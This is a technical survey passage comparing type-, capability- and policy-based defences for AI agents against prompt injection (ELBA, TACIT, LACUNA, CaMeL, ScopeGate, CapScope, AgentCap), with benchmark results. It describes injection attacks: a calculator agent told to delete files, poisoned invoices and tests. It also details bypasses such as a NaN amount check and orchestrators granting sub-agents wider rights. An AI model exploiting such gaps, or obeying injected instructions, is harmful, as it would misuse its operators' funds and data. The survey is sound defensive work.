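A type describes a kind of value, such as a whole number or a date. In most languages, a function's type describes only its inputs and output, so a function that turns a bill into a receipt has the same type whether it pays the bill, emails it to a competitor or does neither.

An effect system adds the missing information. An effect is anything a program does besides computing a result, and the types of these three functions list their effects in braces:

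```
agreedPrice : Contract -> Price
readBill    : File ->{read} Bill
payBill     : Bill ->{pay} Receipt
```

The first function has no effects. The compiler finds the effects of a larger program by taking the union of its parts, so a program that reads a bill and then pays it has the effects {read, pay}. It accepts the program only if

effects(program) ⊆ allowed(context)

The compiler rejects this program because the sub-agent that reads PDFs is limited to {read}. This union only adds up what the program needs, so unlike a union of permissions, it creates no authority.

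The compiler counts every branch, including ones that would never run. It would reject a harmless program that pays only if 2 + 2 = 5. But an accepted program stays within its limit for every possible input, provided the types of the basic functions are accurate. A harness can also attach effect labels to tools and check them at each call, without a type system.

### A calculator that cannot delete files

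In Haskell, a programming language that researchers have long used to study types, any function that touches files or the network has a type marked IO, for input and output. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, propose writing the whole agent in a language like this. The developer calls the model through an ordinary function, `agent`, and the place where the call appears determines what type of result the model's code must produce. Their Haskell version, ELBA, includes this calculator example:

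1. The developer puts an agent call where the program needs an Int, a whole number.
2. A malicious user asks the calculator to delete every file on the server and then compute the factorial of 5.
3. The model complies and writes a program that runs the delete command and returns 120.
4. The delete command has an IO type, and in Haskell a program with an IO step is itself IO. The context requires an Int, so the type checker rejects the program.
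5. ELBA sends the error to the model, which can try again. No file has gone.

A Haskell program of type Int can still return a wrong answer, run forever or throw an exception, for example by dividing by zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore go too far when they list exceptions among the effects that the type rules out. Haskell also has a few functions that hide effects, but Safe Haskell, a restricted version of the language, excludes them.

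An agent with no effects can't pay anyone, so the developer can define a new effect type with only the approved operations. In one example from the paper, an agent compiles bibliographies using DBLP, a database of computer science papers. It can search DBLP, fetch an entry and add an entry to a file. It can add only entries of type Trusted, which only the fetching function can create. The company could do the same with bank accounts. If payment requires a Trusted account and only the supplier register can create one, an account number copied from a PDF is only text. A program that tries to pay it fails the check, regardless of why the model wrote it.

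In 100 bibliography tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The ordinary agent wrote its citations from search results and memory, so part of ELBA's improvement comes from copying entries out of a database, which doesn't need types.

A program written by the model can call `agent` again, and the inner call has to fit its context too. A parent can give its sub-agent a stricter type but not a looser one, so the compiler enforces the narrowing that delegation requires. Zhou and colleagues prove that any property the language guarantees for ordinary well-typed programs also holds for programs with agent calls. The proof replaces each call with ordinary code:

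1. Assume that the model may return any program at all, but limit how deeply agent calls can nest.
2. At depth 0, replace the call with a function that always reports failure.
3. At depth n + 1, replace it with a function that asks the model for a program, checks its type and runs it. Any agent calls inside that program have a depth of at most n, so the proof has already replaced them.
4. By induction, the new program has the same outside effects as the original. It is also an ordinary well-typed program, so the guarantee applies to it.

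The theorem doesn't depend on the model behaving well. But it only carries over guarantees that the language and its libraries already provide, so it doesn't protect against a mistake in the company's payment function.

### Recording which capability a function uses

An effect called "pay" doesn't distinguish between suppliers. The programming language Scala 3 has an experimental feature, capture checking, that records the particular capabilities a value can reach. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it in TACIT, a harness in which the agent submits Scala code instead of calling tools directly. The capabilities are object capabilities, which a program traditionally obtains only through the four routes Miller describes.

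If `birch` is the payer for Birch Paper, a function that takes an amount and pays it through `birch` has the type `Int ->{birch} Receipt`. The part in braces is the capture set. A function of type `Int -> Int` has an empty capture set and is called pure, while one of type `Int => Int` may use any capability. The compiler infers most capture sets.

Capture sets put types in order. For any pure type A,

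A <: A^{birch} <: A^{birch, mailer} <: A^

where X <: Y means that a program may use an X wherever it needs a Y, and A^ may reach any capability. A function that can use only `birch` is therefore acceptable where the context allows both `birch` and `mailer`, but not the other way round.

### One accepted program and one rejected

Pure functions allow a program to compute with a secret that it can't disclose. When an agent's program reads a file from a protected folder, TACIT returns the contents in a container called Classified. This is a simplified definition:

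```scala
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the contents and seals the result in another container. The agent has no way to take the contents out, and because `f` must be pure, it can't send them anywhere either. This program, adapted from one in lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's page on GitHub, passes the check:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/company") {
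  val contract = readClassified("secrets/birch.txt")
  val summary  = chat("Summarise the terms:", contract)
  writeClassified("secrets/birch-summary.txt", summary)
}
```

`chat` sends the contract to a second model that the company trusts and returns the reply sealed. The last step writes the reply to another protected file. The model that wrote the program, which may run on another firm's servers, never receives the text. If the program prints the summary, that model gets only "Classified(****)", while the user's terminal shows the summary itself.

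The compiler rejects this one:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/company") {
  val contract = readClassified("secrets/birch.txt")
  contract.map { text =>
    println(text)
    text
  }
}
```

Printing requires an output capability, so the function passed to `map` has a type like `String ->{io} String`. `map` requires `String -> String`, so the compiler reports an error that the capability can't go into an empty capture set. No part of the program runs, including the line that reads the contract. Writing the text to a file inside `map` fails in the same way. In experiments by Odersky and colleagues, an agent wrote almost the same code to print a GitHub key, and the compiler rejected the program.

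### A capability that cannot leave its block

TACIT grants access to files, commands and websites for the length of one block of code. The company could do the same for payments:

```scala
def withPayer[T](supplier: String, limit: Int)
                (block: Payer^ => T): T

val later = withPayer("Birch Paper", 5000) { payer =>
  () => payer.pay(4200)
}
```

`withPayer` creates a payer, hands it to the block and closes it when the block ends. This block doesn't pay anyone. It returns a function that would make a payment later, and the compiler rejects it as follows:

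1. The returned function uses `payer`, so its type is `() ->{payer} Receipt`.
2. T is the type of the block's result, and it has to make sense outside the block.
3. The name `payer` doesn't exist outside the block, so no possible T can include it, and the types can't match.

If the block made the payment and returned the receipt, which is plain data, the compiler would accept it. In one run, an agent did make the mistake of trying to return a list of file references from a block that was about to close.

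With Miller's forwarder, the company has to remember to switch off access, while here the compiler ensures that no usable reference is left over. But the end of the block is fixed in advance, so the company would still need a forwarder to withdraw a payer while the program is running.

### What TACIT requires, and what it trusts

Odersky and colleagues require three properties of the language in which an agent writes:

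- Capability safety: A program can't forge a capability or hide the fact that it needs one. Otherwise the agent could make its own permission to open a Classified container.
- Capability completeness: Capabilities control every effect that matters for safety, except those that the harness can contain at run time. If printing needed no capability, the rejected program above would have passed.
- Local purity: A type can require that one part of a program uses only certain capabilities, or none. The rest of the program can still have effects.

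Ordinary Scala lacks the first property, because it lets a programmer override a value's type or look up functions by name at run time. Scala 3.8.3 introduced safe mode, an experimental subset without these features. The GitHub page describes a version of TACIT that enforced the restrictions by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns, and says a move to the official mode is planned. Such a search can miss patterns nobody anticipated. Researchers have used computers to check proofs of the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say they have yet to prove that safe mode provides capability safety and local purity.

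The design trusts the compiler, the library of capabilities, the runtime that executes the code and the second model that sees secrets. Types can show that this second model receives no capabilities, but not that it forgets one contract before it reads the next, so the harness has to ensure that. The model that writes the code can be entirely hostile. There are also several gaps:

- Exceptions: A function can reveal something by failing, for example by dividing by zero only if the contract mentions a discount. Scala's *Safe Mode* explains that tracking exceptions is impractical because so many ordinary operations can fail. TACIT catches failures at run time instead and turns them into values, which it can seal like any other data.
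- Library code assumed safe: A developer can mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents call it even if it uses forbidden features. One of Scala's examples is a mail sender that asks the user before it sends anything. The compiler doesn't check that it really asks. If a bug skipped the question, every program that used the module would still pass.
- Outside commands: A command that TACIT starts runs outside Scala, where only a list of permitted commands limits it.
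- Hidden signals: Types don't cover timing, which the classical model leaves out too.
- Other tools: An agent that keeps its usual shell tool can ignore TACIT altogether, so the developers recommend disabling such tools.

### Should a capability ever be global?

The classical object-capability model forbids global capabilities because they amount to ambient authority. A program must receive all its authority at its entry point and pass each part the authority it needs, so adopting the model can mean rewriting much of an existing system.

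Odersky and colleagues argue that tracked types make the ban unnecessary. Suppose a program has a global object `Console.out` for printing. Any function can name it, but a function that does so has the type `() ->{Console.out} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. The compiler rejects that function where the context requires a pure one. A global object that depends on `Console` must declare the dependency in a `uses` clause.

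The argument holds wherever a type limits which capabilities a function may use. But a function of type `=>` may use any capability, including every global one it can name, which brings back ambient authority. The protection also depends on all code passing through the compiler, whereas in seL4 a program without a capability can't use the resource, however it was compiled. Global capabilities seem reasonable for an agent whose programs all go through one checker, but less so for a process that also loads unchecked code.

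### TACIT's experiments

To test safety, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections, for 120 trials, and added 11 requests from a malicious user, six of which pretended to come from someone with authority. They ran everything twice, once with the secrets in Classified containers and once with them in ordinary text.

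With the containers, neither model's output contained a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 129 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 120. MiniMax complied with 8 of the 11 malicious requests. Sonnet resisted the injections in all 120 injection trials even without the containers, so they could only make a difference for Sonnet on the malicious requests. The 10 injections were fixed in advance, and an attacker who studied TACIT might attack its library instead.

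The containers did not make the agents less useful here. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with them and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with them and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's 83.3% is partly an artefact, because in those runs Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

A second set of experiments measured whether writing Scala makes agents worse at their tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls in both domains tested. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the τ²-bench programs failed to compile at first, and those usually needed one or two more attempts. Compiling took less than a second. The reusable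 part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each τ²-bench domain needed a few hundred more to describe its tools.

### Tracking data while the program runs

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks data instead of code, and does so during execution. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the PDF, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
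2. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
3. When the program needs the total from the bill, a second model without tools extracts it. The result keeps the PDF's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels of the arguments with a policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the supplier register, it refuses to pay a number from the PDF.

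An injection in the PDF can't change the program, because the planner finished writing it before anyone opened the file. But the program also can't adapt, so if the bill refers to a credit note that the planner didn't expect, the program won't look for it. Odersky and colleagues add that CaMeL's Python has no user-defined or recursive functions, and that values lose their labels once they enter a model's conversation as ordinary text.

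ELBA falls between the two designs. Its types force every effect through an existing Haskell library, LIO, which tracks information at run time. LIO keeps one label for the whole computation and lowers the label's trust level whenever the program reads something less trustworthy. After reading a supplier's PDF, the invoice agent would lose the right to pay. It could instead have a sub-agent read the PDF in isolation and return a sealed result, which would leave the invoice agent's label unchanged.

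| System | Checked before the program runs | Checked while it runs | What a refusal leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Which capabilities each function can use | File paths, websites and commands | After a type error, nothing; after a run-time error, earlier actions |
| ELBA | Which kinds of effect the program can have | File paths, sources and destinations of data | The same |
| CaMeL | Nothing about the flow of data | Source and permitted readers of each value | Earlier actions |

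ELBA could therefore repeat the invoice agent's original problem, by making a payment and then refusing the email.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, the test environment that Muruaga used, and compared the results with CaMeL's published ones. Each system let through one of about 1,900 attacks. In TACIT's one failure, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%, but the gap was much smaller in the other three domains. With o4-mini-high, CaMeL did better in all four domains, completing 81.4% of the office tasks to TACIT's 52.9%. Odersky and colleagues call the two systems comparable, which overstates TACIT's performance with o4-mini-high.

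### What happens if every injection works

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 workplace chat tasks, using four newer models. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. Both systems' policies therefore stopped many legitimate tasks.

All four models resisted all 105 standard injections even without policies, so the standard test could not measure the policies' effect. Zhou and colleagues then changed ELBA so that any sub-agent that received an injection got only the attacker's text and no task of its own. This is a better test of the types because the result no longer depends on the model's ability to resist injections.

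| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, with policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Each figure is out of 735 runs. The perfect scores include 29 runs, out of 2,940 in all, that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks because the agent had opened a certain web page. Zhou and colleagues reviewed all 29 by hand and found no violation of their policy.

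The protection reduced the number of completed tasks by a third or more. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it calls the model again after reading new data. Type errors had little effect. Runs averaged 0.13 retries, and 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced a well-typed program.

### LACUNA

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Lausanne group behind TACIT, moves the model's code further into the program. A developer leaves a gap in a Scala program, written `agent[T](task)`, where T is the type of result needed. When execution reaches the gap, the model writes code for it, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there. The code can use only the names and capabilities available at that point.

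The paper uses an example to show why the whole piece of code should be checked before any of it runs. A model has to subtract 50 from a variable called `balance`, which contains 100, and return the new balance as a number. The model writes code that subtracts 50 but returns a sentence. The compiler rejects the code before it runs, so `balance` is still 100. A language that finds type errors only while running, such as Python, would already have done the subtraction.

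However, this applies to only one gap at a time. If the code for the first gap pays a bill and the program then reaches a second gap that the model can't fill, the payment has already happened. To get the full benefit, the developer has to put actions that belong together into the same piece of code.

LACUNA also removes a limitation of Classified. In TACIT, the agent has to write the function for `map` before anyone has seen the contract. In LACUNA, the function can contain a gap for a trusted local model, which reads the contract and then writes suitable code. The compiler still requires that code to be pure.

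LACUNA did worse relative to ordinary tool calls than TACIT had in its experiments. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe this as on par, but the difference is about 55 tasks. The results don't directly contradict TACIT's, because the LACUNA tests used other models, added two domains and switched off the models' reasoning. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the compiler rejected 3.2% of programs for retail tasks and 89% for telecom tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen much less Scala than Python in training. Stronger models will probably narrow the gap, since they make fewer type errors.

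On AgentDojo, LACUNA completed slightly more tasks than TACIT in seven of eight comparisons, but it let eight attacks through while TACIT let through one. Zhao and colleagues consider this consistent with attackers misusing capabilities that the tasks needed.

### Paying and notifying in one program

The company keeps supplier contracts in a protected folder. It asks the invoice agent to pay a 4,200-euro bill for order 118 if the price matches the contract, and then to notify the supplier. The agent's first program reads the contract and tries to make the payment inside `map`. Paying uses a capability, which `map` doesn't allow, so the compiler rejects the program and nothing is sent to the bank.

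Types have blocked a legitimate step here, because the agent can't act on a sealed price at all. The company therefore writes a library function, `payIfPriceMatches`, and marks it as assumed safe. It opens the sealed price, compares it with the purchase order, pays if they match and reports whether it did. This deliberately releases one fact about the contract. The function accepts each order only once and takes the amount from the purchasing system, so a misled agent can't discover a price by trying one amount after another. The agent's second program passes:

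```scala
requestFileSystem("/company") {
  val contract = readClassified("contracts/birch.txt")
  val price = chat("Reply with only the price agreed for order 118:",
                   contract)
  if payIfPriceMatches(order118, price) then
    sendPaymentNotice(order118)
}
```

The company had forbidden any single session to both read contracts and send email. It can lift that rule for programs like this one, because the contract stays sealed and the notice contains only details of the order. The bank pays, and Birch Paper gets its notice. The company still has to trust its new function, which no compiler has checked. Most agents still request one tool at a time, so there is no complete program to check.

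## Checks at each tool call, compared with object capabilities

When an agent requests one tool at a time, the harness makes two separate decisions. At the start of a session, it decides which tools the model can request. Then, for each request, it decides whether the call may go ahead with those arguments. Suppose the company gives its invoice agent a tool called `pay`, and the model requests a payment of 4,200 euros to a certain account. Permission to request payments doesn't make this payment acceptable. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't help much, because a thief's account number can also have a valid format.

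Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, likewise separate the tools an agent can call from the actions it has permission to take. They add that permission for one step doesn't extend to the next. An agent that may read a supplier's contract still needs separate permission to send it to an outside service, even if the service only summarises it.

### An audit of three frameworks

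Many developers build agents with frameworks, which supply a ready-made harness. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three of them in June: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The question was whether the framework compares the model's actual argument values with a policy before it runs a tool, and refuses whatever the policy doesn't allow. None of the three does this by default:

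- LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by the name the model gave, usually check the shape of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks that observe each call, but a callback's answer can't veto one.
- LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists, then passes it the model's arguments.
- Stripe's toolkit lets the developer choose the available actions and restrict the key that the toolkit uses. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency, customer and redirect address that the model supplied.

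Developers can add their own check, and LangChain has an optional step in which a person approves calls. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the gaps as design choices that leave checking to the developer, and doesn't allege a vulnerability in any of the three. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may check more.

The gap matters only if models request unauthorised actions. In Mellafe Zuvic's companion benchmark, 12 cheaper models attempted the attacker's action in 60.3% of trials on average, and 15 flagship models did so in 18.9%. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These rates are far higher than those in the public competition described earlier, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a real attack would work.

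Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a small program between the model and the tools, with no language model in it. It applies five rules to each call:

1. Scope: The policy must list the tool.
2. Authorisation: Each restricted argument, such as an account, must be on a list of allowed values.
3. Money: The amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: If the action needs an idempotency key, a trusted source must have supplied one.
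5. Default: ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the checks.

The wording of the third rule fixes a bug in an earlier version, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. That check let through the special value NaN ("not a number"), because the comparison "NaN is greater than the ceiling" is always false. The current version accepts an amount only if it lies inside the range, which NaN never does.

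To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed call that redirected a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. ScopeGate refused the same call because the account wasn't on the list. It also refused 48 prepared attempts to get around the check, and 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and could try again. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test. A fixed rule doesn't fail at random, so these counts only show that neither set of attacks found another hole like the one NaN exposed.

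For the invoice agent, the list of allowed accounts would contain all 400 suppliers. ScopeGate tests each argument separately and keeps no running total, so an injection could still make the agent pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one several times.

Mellafe Zuvic also insists that no part of the policy may come from a model, even in advance, because an injection that corrupts a call could corrupt the policy too. A company with a supplier register can meet this requirement, but it's much harder for an agent that repairs software, because every repair involves different files and commands.

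### Capabilities in CapScope

CapScope, the harness by Bouras and colleagues, is for coding agents. It lets a model help to write the policy, but only before any model has opened a project file. Its capabilities have the form

Cap[e, φ]

where e is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test that takes the arguments of a call and answers yes or no. A capability covers a call if the tool has effect e and the arguments pass φ. The harness keeps each agent's capabilities in a separate store, Σ, that no model can read or change.

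For reading and writing, φ works out where the path leads, then checks whether the file is inside a certain folder. For commands, it splits the text into individual commands and checks that each one either begins with an allowed sequence of words or is a standard command for looking at files. An agent that may run `pytest`, a program that runs a project's tests, can also run `pytest tests/`, but it can't add a second command that its capabilities don't cover.

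CapScope has three rules:

1. Mint creates capabilities. A separate model call reads the user's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes what the task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and turns it into a ceiling, D, for the whole task. If the agent later needs more, only the user can approve it, and the approval counts as a new Mint.
2. Derive narrows them. An agent that starts a sub-agent requests a set of capabilities for it, C′. The harness installs C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D} and drops the rest. Here c′ ⪯ c means that both have the same effect type and that c allows every call that c′ allows.
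3. Invoke uses them. The harness runs a call only if some capability in that agent's own store covers it. Otherwise the model receives a refusal.

Only Mint creates new authority and only Invoke runs a tool, so every action traces back to something that trusted code or the user approved. Nothing the model reads later can expand the authority they approved.

The tests are simple because Derive requires the harness to compare scopes. In principle, φ could be any program, but the harness would then have to determine whether one program accepts everything that another accepts, which no general method can do. With folders, it only has to check whether one path lies below another. For example, a grant for src/parser.py is narrower than a grant for src. The harness can compare commands word by word in the same way. These simple tests mean that a scope can't express a limit such as "only during office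 hours".

In one of their examples, a developer asks agents to repair a login module. The ceiling allows agents to read the project, write in src, and run two checking programs. An orchestrator, the agent that plans the work, starts a runner that may read the tests and run `pytest`, and later a patcher that may write in src. A poisoned test then prints an instruction to change a security key in src. If the runner tries to obey, the harness refuses the write because the runner's store has no write capability. A single policy for the whole task couldn't block this write, because the repair also requires writing in src.

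### CapScope's 300 runs

Bouras and colleagues ran three trials of every combination of five small Python repairs, five places for an injection and four kinds of authorisation, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used Qwen3.5-flash and the same four agents: an orchestrator, a runner, a patcher and a verifier. The injections were requests for ordinary project actions that the repair didn't need, and each action left a trace on the disk.

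| Authorisation | Injected effect ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangers such as secret files and destructive commands, but it had almost no effect here because the injected actions looked like normal work. Writing a policy for each task helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came with CapScope, which gives each agent its own permissions.

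The model was no less susceptible to prompt injection under CapScope. It proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and in 27 of those it did so more than once, which accounts for some of the extra time. Five runs hit the 15-minute limit, which pulled the mean time well above the median of 208 seconds. Nobody was available to approve or reject calls, and a person who rejected the first attempt might have prevented many of the repeated ones.

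Only two of CapScope's seven failed repairs happened because the ceiling was too narrow. In two others, the runner worked out the correct fix but the workflow never passed it to the patcher. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that the harness loads automatically. Attacks through that file succeeded in 3 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 under the shared policy for each task. Bouras and colleagues explain that a grant can be wider than the subtask needs, and that injected text can influence which permissions a sub-agent receives. The second problem is worse because the harness checks the orchestrator's own calls against a narrow store, while the orchestrator's grants only have to fit under the ceiling for the whole task. A misled orchestrator that lacks what Miller calls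 permission to write a file can therefore still have the authority to do so, by starting a sub-agent that can write it.

CapScope also doesn't control what an allowed command does once it starts. `pytest` runs the project's own code, so a permitted command can run malicious code from a poisoned project, and the company would still need a sandbox. The evidence covers only small repairs and one model. Longer tasks would probably expose more mistakes in the ceiling.

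### AgentCap

CapScope's capabilities last for a whole session. The system in *AgentCap*, from November 2026, issues a new one for each call:

1. The model requests a tool and declares an intent, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine issues a signed token if seven conditions hold. AgentCap must not have isolated the agent for earlier behaviour, the tool must be in its catalogue, and the policy must allow the declared intent. Sensitive arguments need an acceptable origin, and the agent needs a high enough trust score. It must also already hold any prerequisite tokens, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination.
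3. A gateway in front of the tool checks the token's signature, holder, expiry and remaining uses. It then checks that the requested action and resource match the token, and forwards the call.

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call, and the agent must have checked the balance first.

The condition on the origin of arguments gives the most protection against false invoices. The policy's author marks the user's instructions and certain data fields as trusted, and free text from tools as untrusted. If a recipient appears only in untrusted text, AgentCap blocks the payment. If the user's instructions also name that recipient, the payment can go ahead. Checking the declared intent adds less protection, because a misled model can declare that it is paying a bill.

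*ToolFence* describes finer rules of this kind. A rule can fix an argument's value in advance, require it to come from a specified field of an earlier tool's result, or let the model choose it. For example, the company could require account numbers to come from the supplier register.

An AgentCap token records the agent, action and resource, but not the recipient or the amount. The design therefore relies on the trusted software around the model to send the tool the same arguments that the policy engine approved. When one agent delegates to another, the new token can allow fewer uses and expire sooner, but it covers the same action and resource, so an agent that may pay anyone can't issue a token for paying only Birch Paper.

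Under the sample policy, the trust score could also let an attacker who can't steal any money stop the company from paying its suppliers. By default the score starts at 0.8, each refusal reduces it by 30%, and each normal result moves it 1% of the way back towards 1. The policy requires at least 0.8 for payments. One refused call would therefore leave the agent at 0.56, and it would need 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again. Any payment it requested in the meantime would also be refused, and three refusals in a row would isolate the agent.

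*AgentCap* reports tests on all 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo and all 1,054 in InjecAgent:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without and with | Loss on tasks without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
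| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The losses on tasks without attacks are based on small samples. InjecAgent had only 51 such cases, so 11.7 points is about six tasks. Each figure comes from a single run. The 33% for GPT-5.4 is surprisingly high, given that the same model resisted every standard AgentDojo injection in ELBA's chat tests. AgentCap tested the model with reasoning switched off, which may explain part of the difference.

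Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only had to make the model write a certain answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

*AgentCap* also compares the system with Progent, which Muruaga tested too. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35% of tasks without attacks and 74.88% under attack, while Progent completed 68.04% and 59.64% and let more attacks through. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people wrote AgentCap's policies for each domain after reading the tools and the user tasks, whereas a model generated Progent's during the run. With handwritten policies, Progent stopped every attack in Muruaga's tests, so much of the gap may come from who wrote the policies.

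### Measured against the nine conditions

Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor and say that it isn't an object-capability system, because the model still names resources with strings and a table in the harness supplies the permission. DelegateGuard, by Tran-Truong and colleagues, has a similar table, and its designers treat everything the model outputs as advice. Here is how CapScope and AgentCap compare with the nine conditions for object capabilities:

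| Condition | CapScope | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| Unforgeable references | Permissions yes, names no | Tokens yes, names no |
| Naming carries permission | No | No |
| No ambient authority | No; any matching entry in the store counts | Partly; each request names one capability and an intent |
| Separate instances | Yes | Yes |
| New resources | Partly; a folder grant covers new files | No; the catalogue is fixed |
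| Control by the holder | Partly; the harness filters grants | Partly; the policy must allow the delegation |
| Composition | No | No |
| Controlled passing | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated loading | Sub-agents mostly, commands no | Partly; new agents start without tokens but can request them |

Both systems keep agents well separated. An agent can send another agent any message, but the message conveys no permission. The systems' weaknesses come mainly from the second, third and seventh conditions.

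### What the strings cost

CapScope allows a call if anything in the agent's store covers it, so the agent never has to specify which permission it is using. Hardy's compiler would still have the confused deputy problem under this rule, because its store would need to cover the statistics file. CapScope can avoid this by giving the two jobs to separate agents, but only when someone can separate the jobs.

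Path strings also have to be interpreted, first by the harness and then again by the tool. If somebody changes a link in between, the harness approves one file and the tool opens another. Capability experts discussed this problem in a mailing-list thread, *String processing errors*, which Karp (2026) began by asking about granting access to everything in a folder. Karp's answer is that such a grant isn't itself a capability, because it covers many files. It should only let its holder ask for a capability to one file, by looking up a name in a list that the owner keeps. Looking up a name that isn't on the list returns nothing. Niyikiza, whose article prompted the thread, describes the difference as selecting from a set instead of constructing a name.

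Rice objected in Karp's thread that people would treat the list like an ordinary shared folder. Anyone who adds a file to it gives that file to everybody who already has access, possibly without noticing. CapScope's folder grants have the same weakness. If a clerk saves a salary list in invoices/2026 by mistake, every sub-agent with access to that folder can read it.

CapScope also lacks the wrappers that object capabilities allow. Adding a new kind of limit requires changing the harness and extending Derive to compare it, instead of putting one more object in front of a payer. In exchange, the harness can compare any two permissions without reading code, which nobody could do with the two payers in the earlier example.

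Even real object capabilities would leave some attacks open. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk define a program as free of confused deputies if, for each protected location, either the attacker can't influence the value that ends up there or the attacker could have written that value directly. They then show that capabilities don't guarantee this. In their example, a trusted program holds a permanent reference to a protected location and copies into it a number from a place that the attacker can change. A capability system allows the copy because the attacker never supplied a reference. An invoice agent with a payer for Birch Paper has the same flaw if it copies the amount from the PDF.

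Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities prevent all such attacks only under restrictions that rule out nearly every useful program. Tracking where values came from covers more cases. Their most complete version also tracks what influenced the program's decisions, and it prevents all of these attacks. But with a language model it would have the same drawback as LIO's single label, because every call after the first PDF would be treated as untrusted. AgentCap uses a weaker check that tracks the values of arguments but not why the model chose them, so the check passes if an injection persuades the agent to pay another supplier whose account is also in trusted data.

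### When the holder can be misled

An object-capability design relies on programs to hold their references carefully, and an auditor can read the code of the programs that matter most. Nobody can read a language model that way, so the auditor has to assume it will do anything its permissions allow. Giving the model few permissions therefore matters more than whether it can select the right one for each job, because an attacker may influence the selection.

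A table outside the model has advantages for such a holder. The model can't email a permission to a stranger if it never had a copy. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a test in which the model's instructions contained a signed token and said that high-risk calls required it. When the conversation included a false record, three OpenAI models attempted the forbidden call without a token in 99.4% to 100% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. Software that refuses any high-risk call without a valid token would have stopped all of those attempts.

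The company can also delete a table entry while the agent runs, and the next call that relies on it fails, even if no one set up a forwarder in advance. Zhang's runtime reserves part of a limited budget before it starts an outside action, which a check on a program's text can't do. Existing tools keep working because they still receive the strings they expect.

The table protects only against what its rules cover. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has computer-checked proofs, but the monitor can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. If a trusted directory returns the wrong address, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and approve that address.

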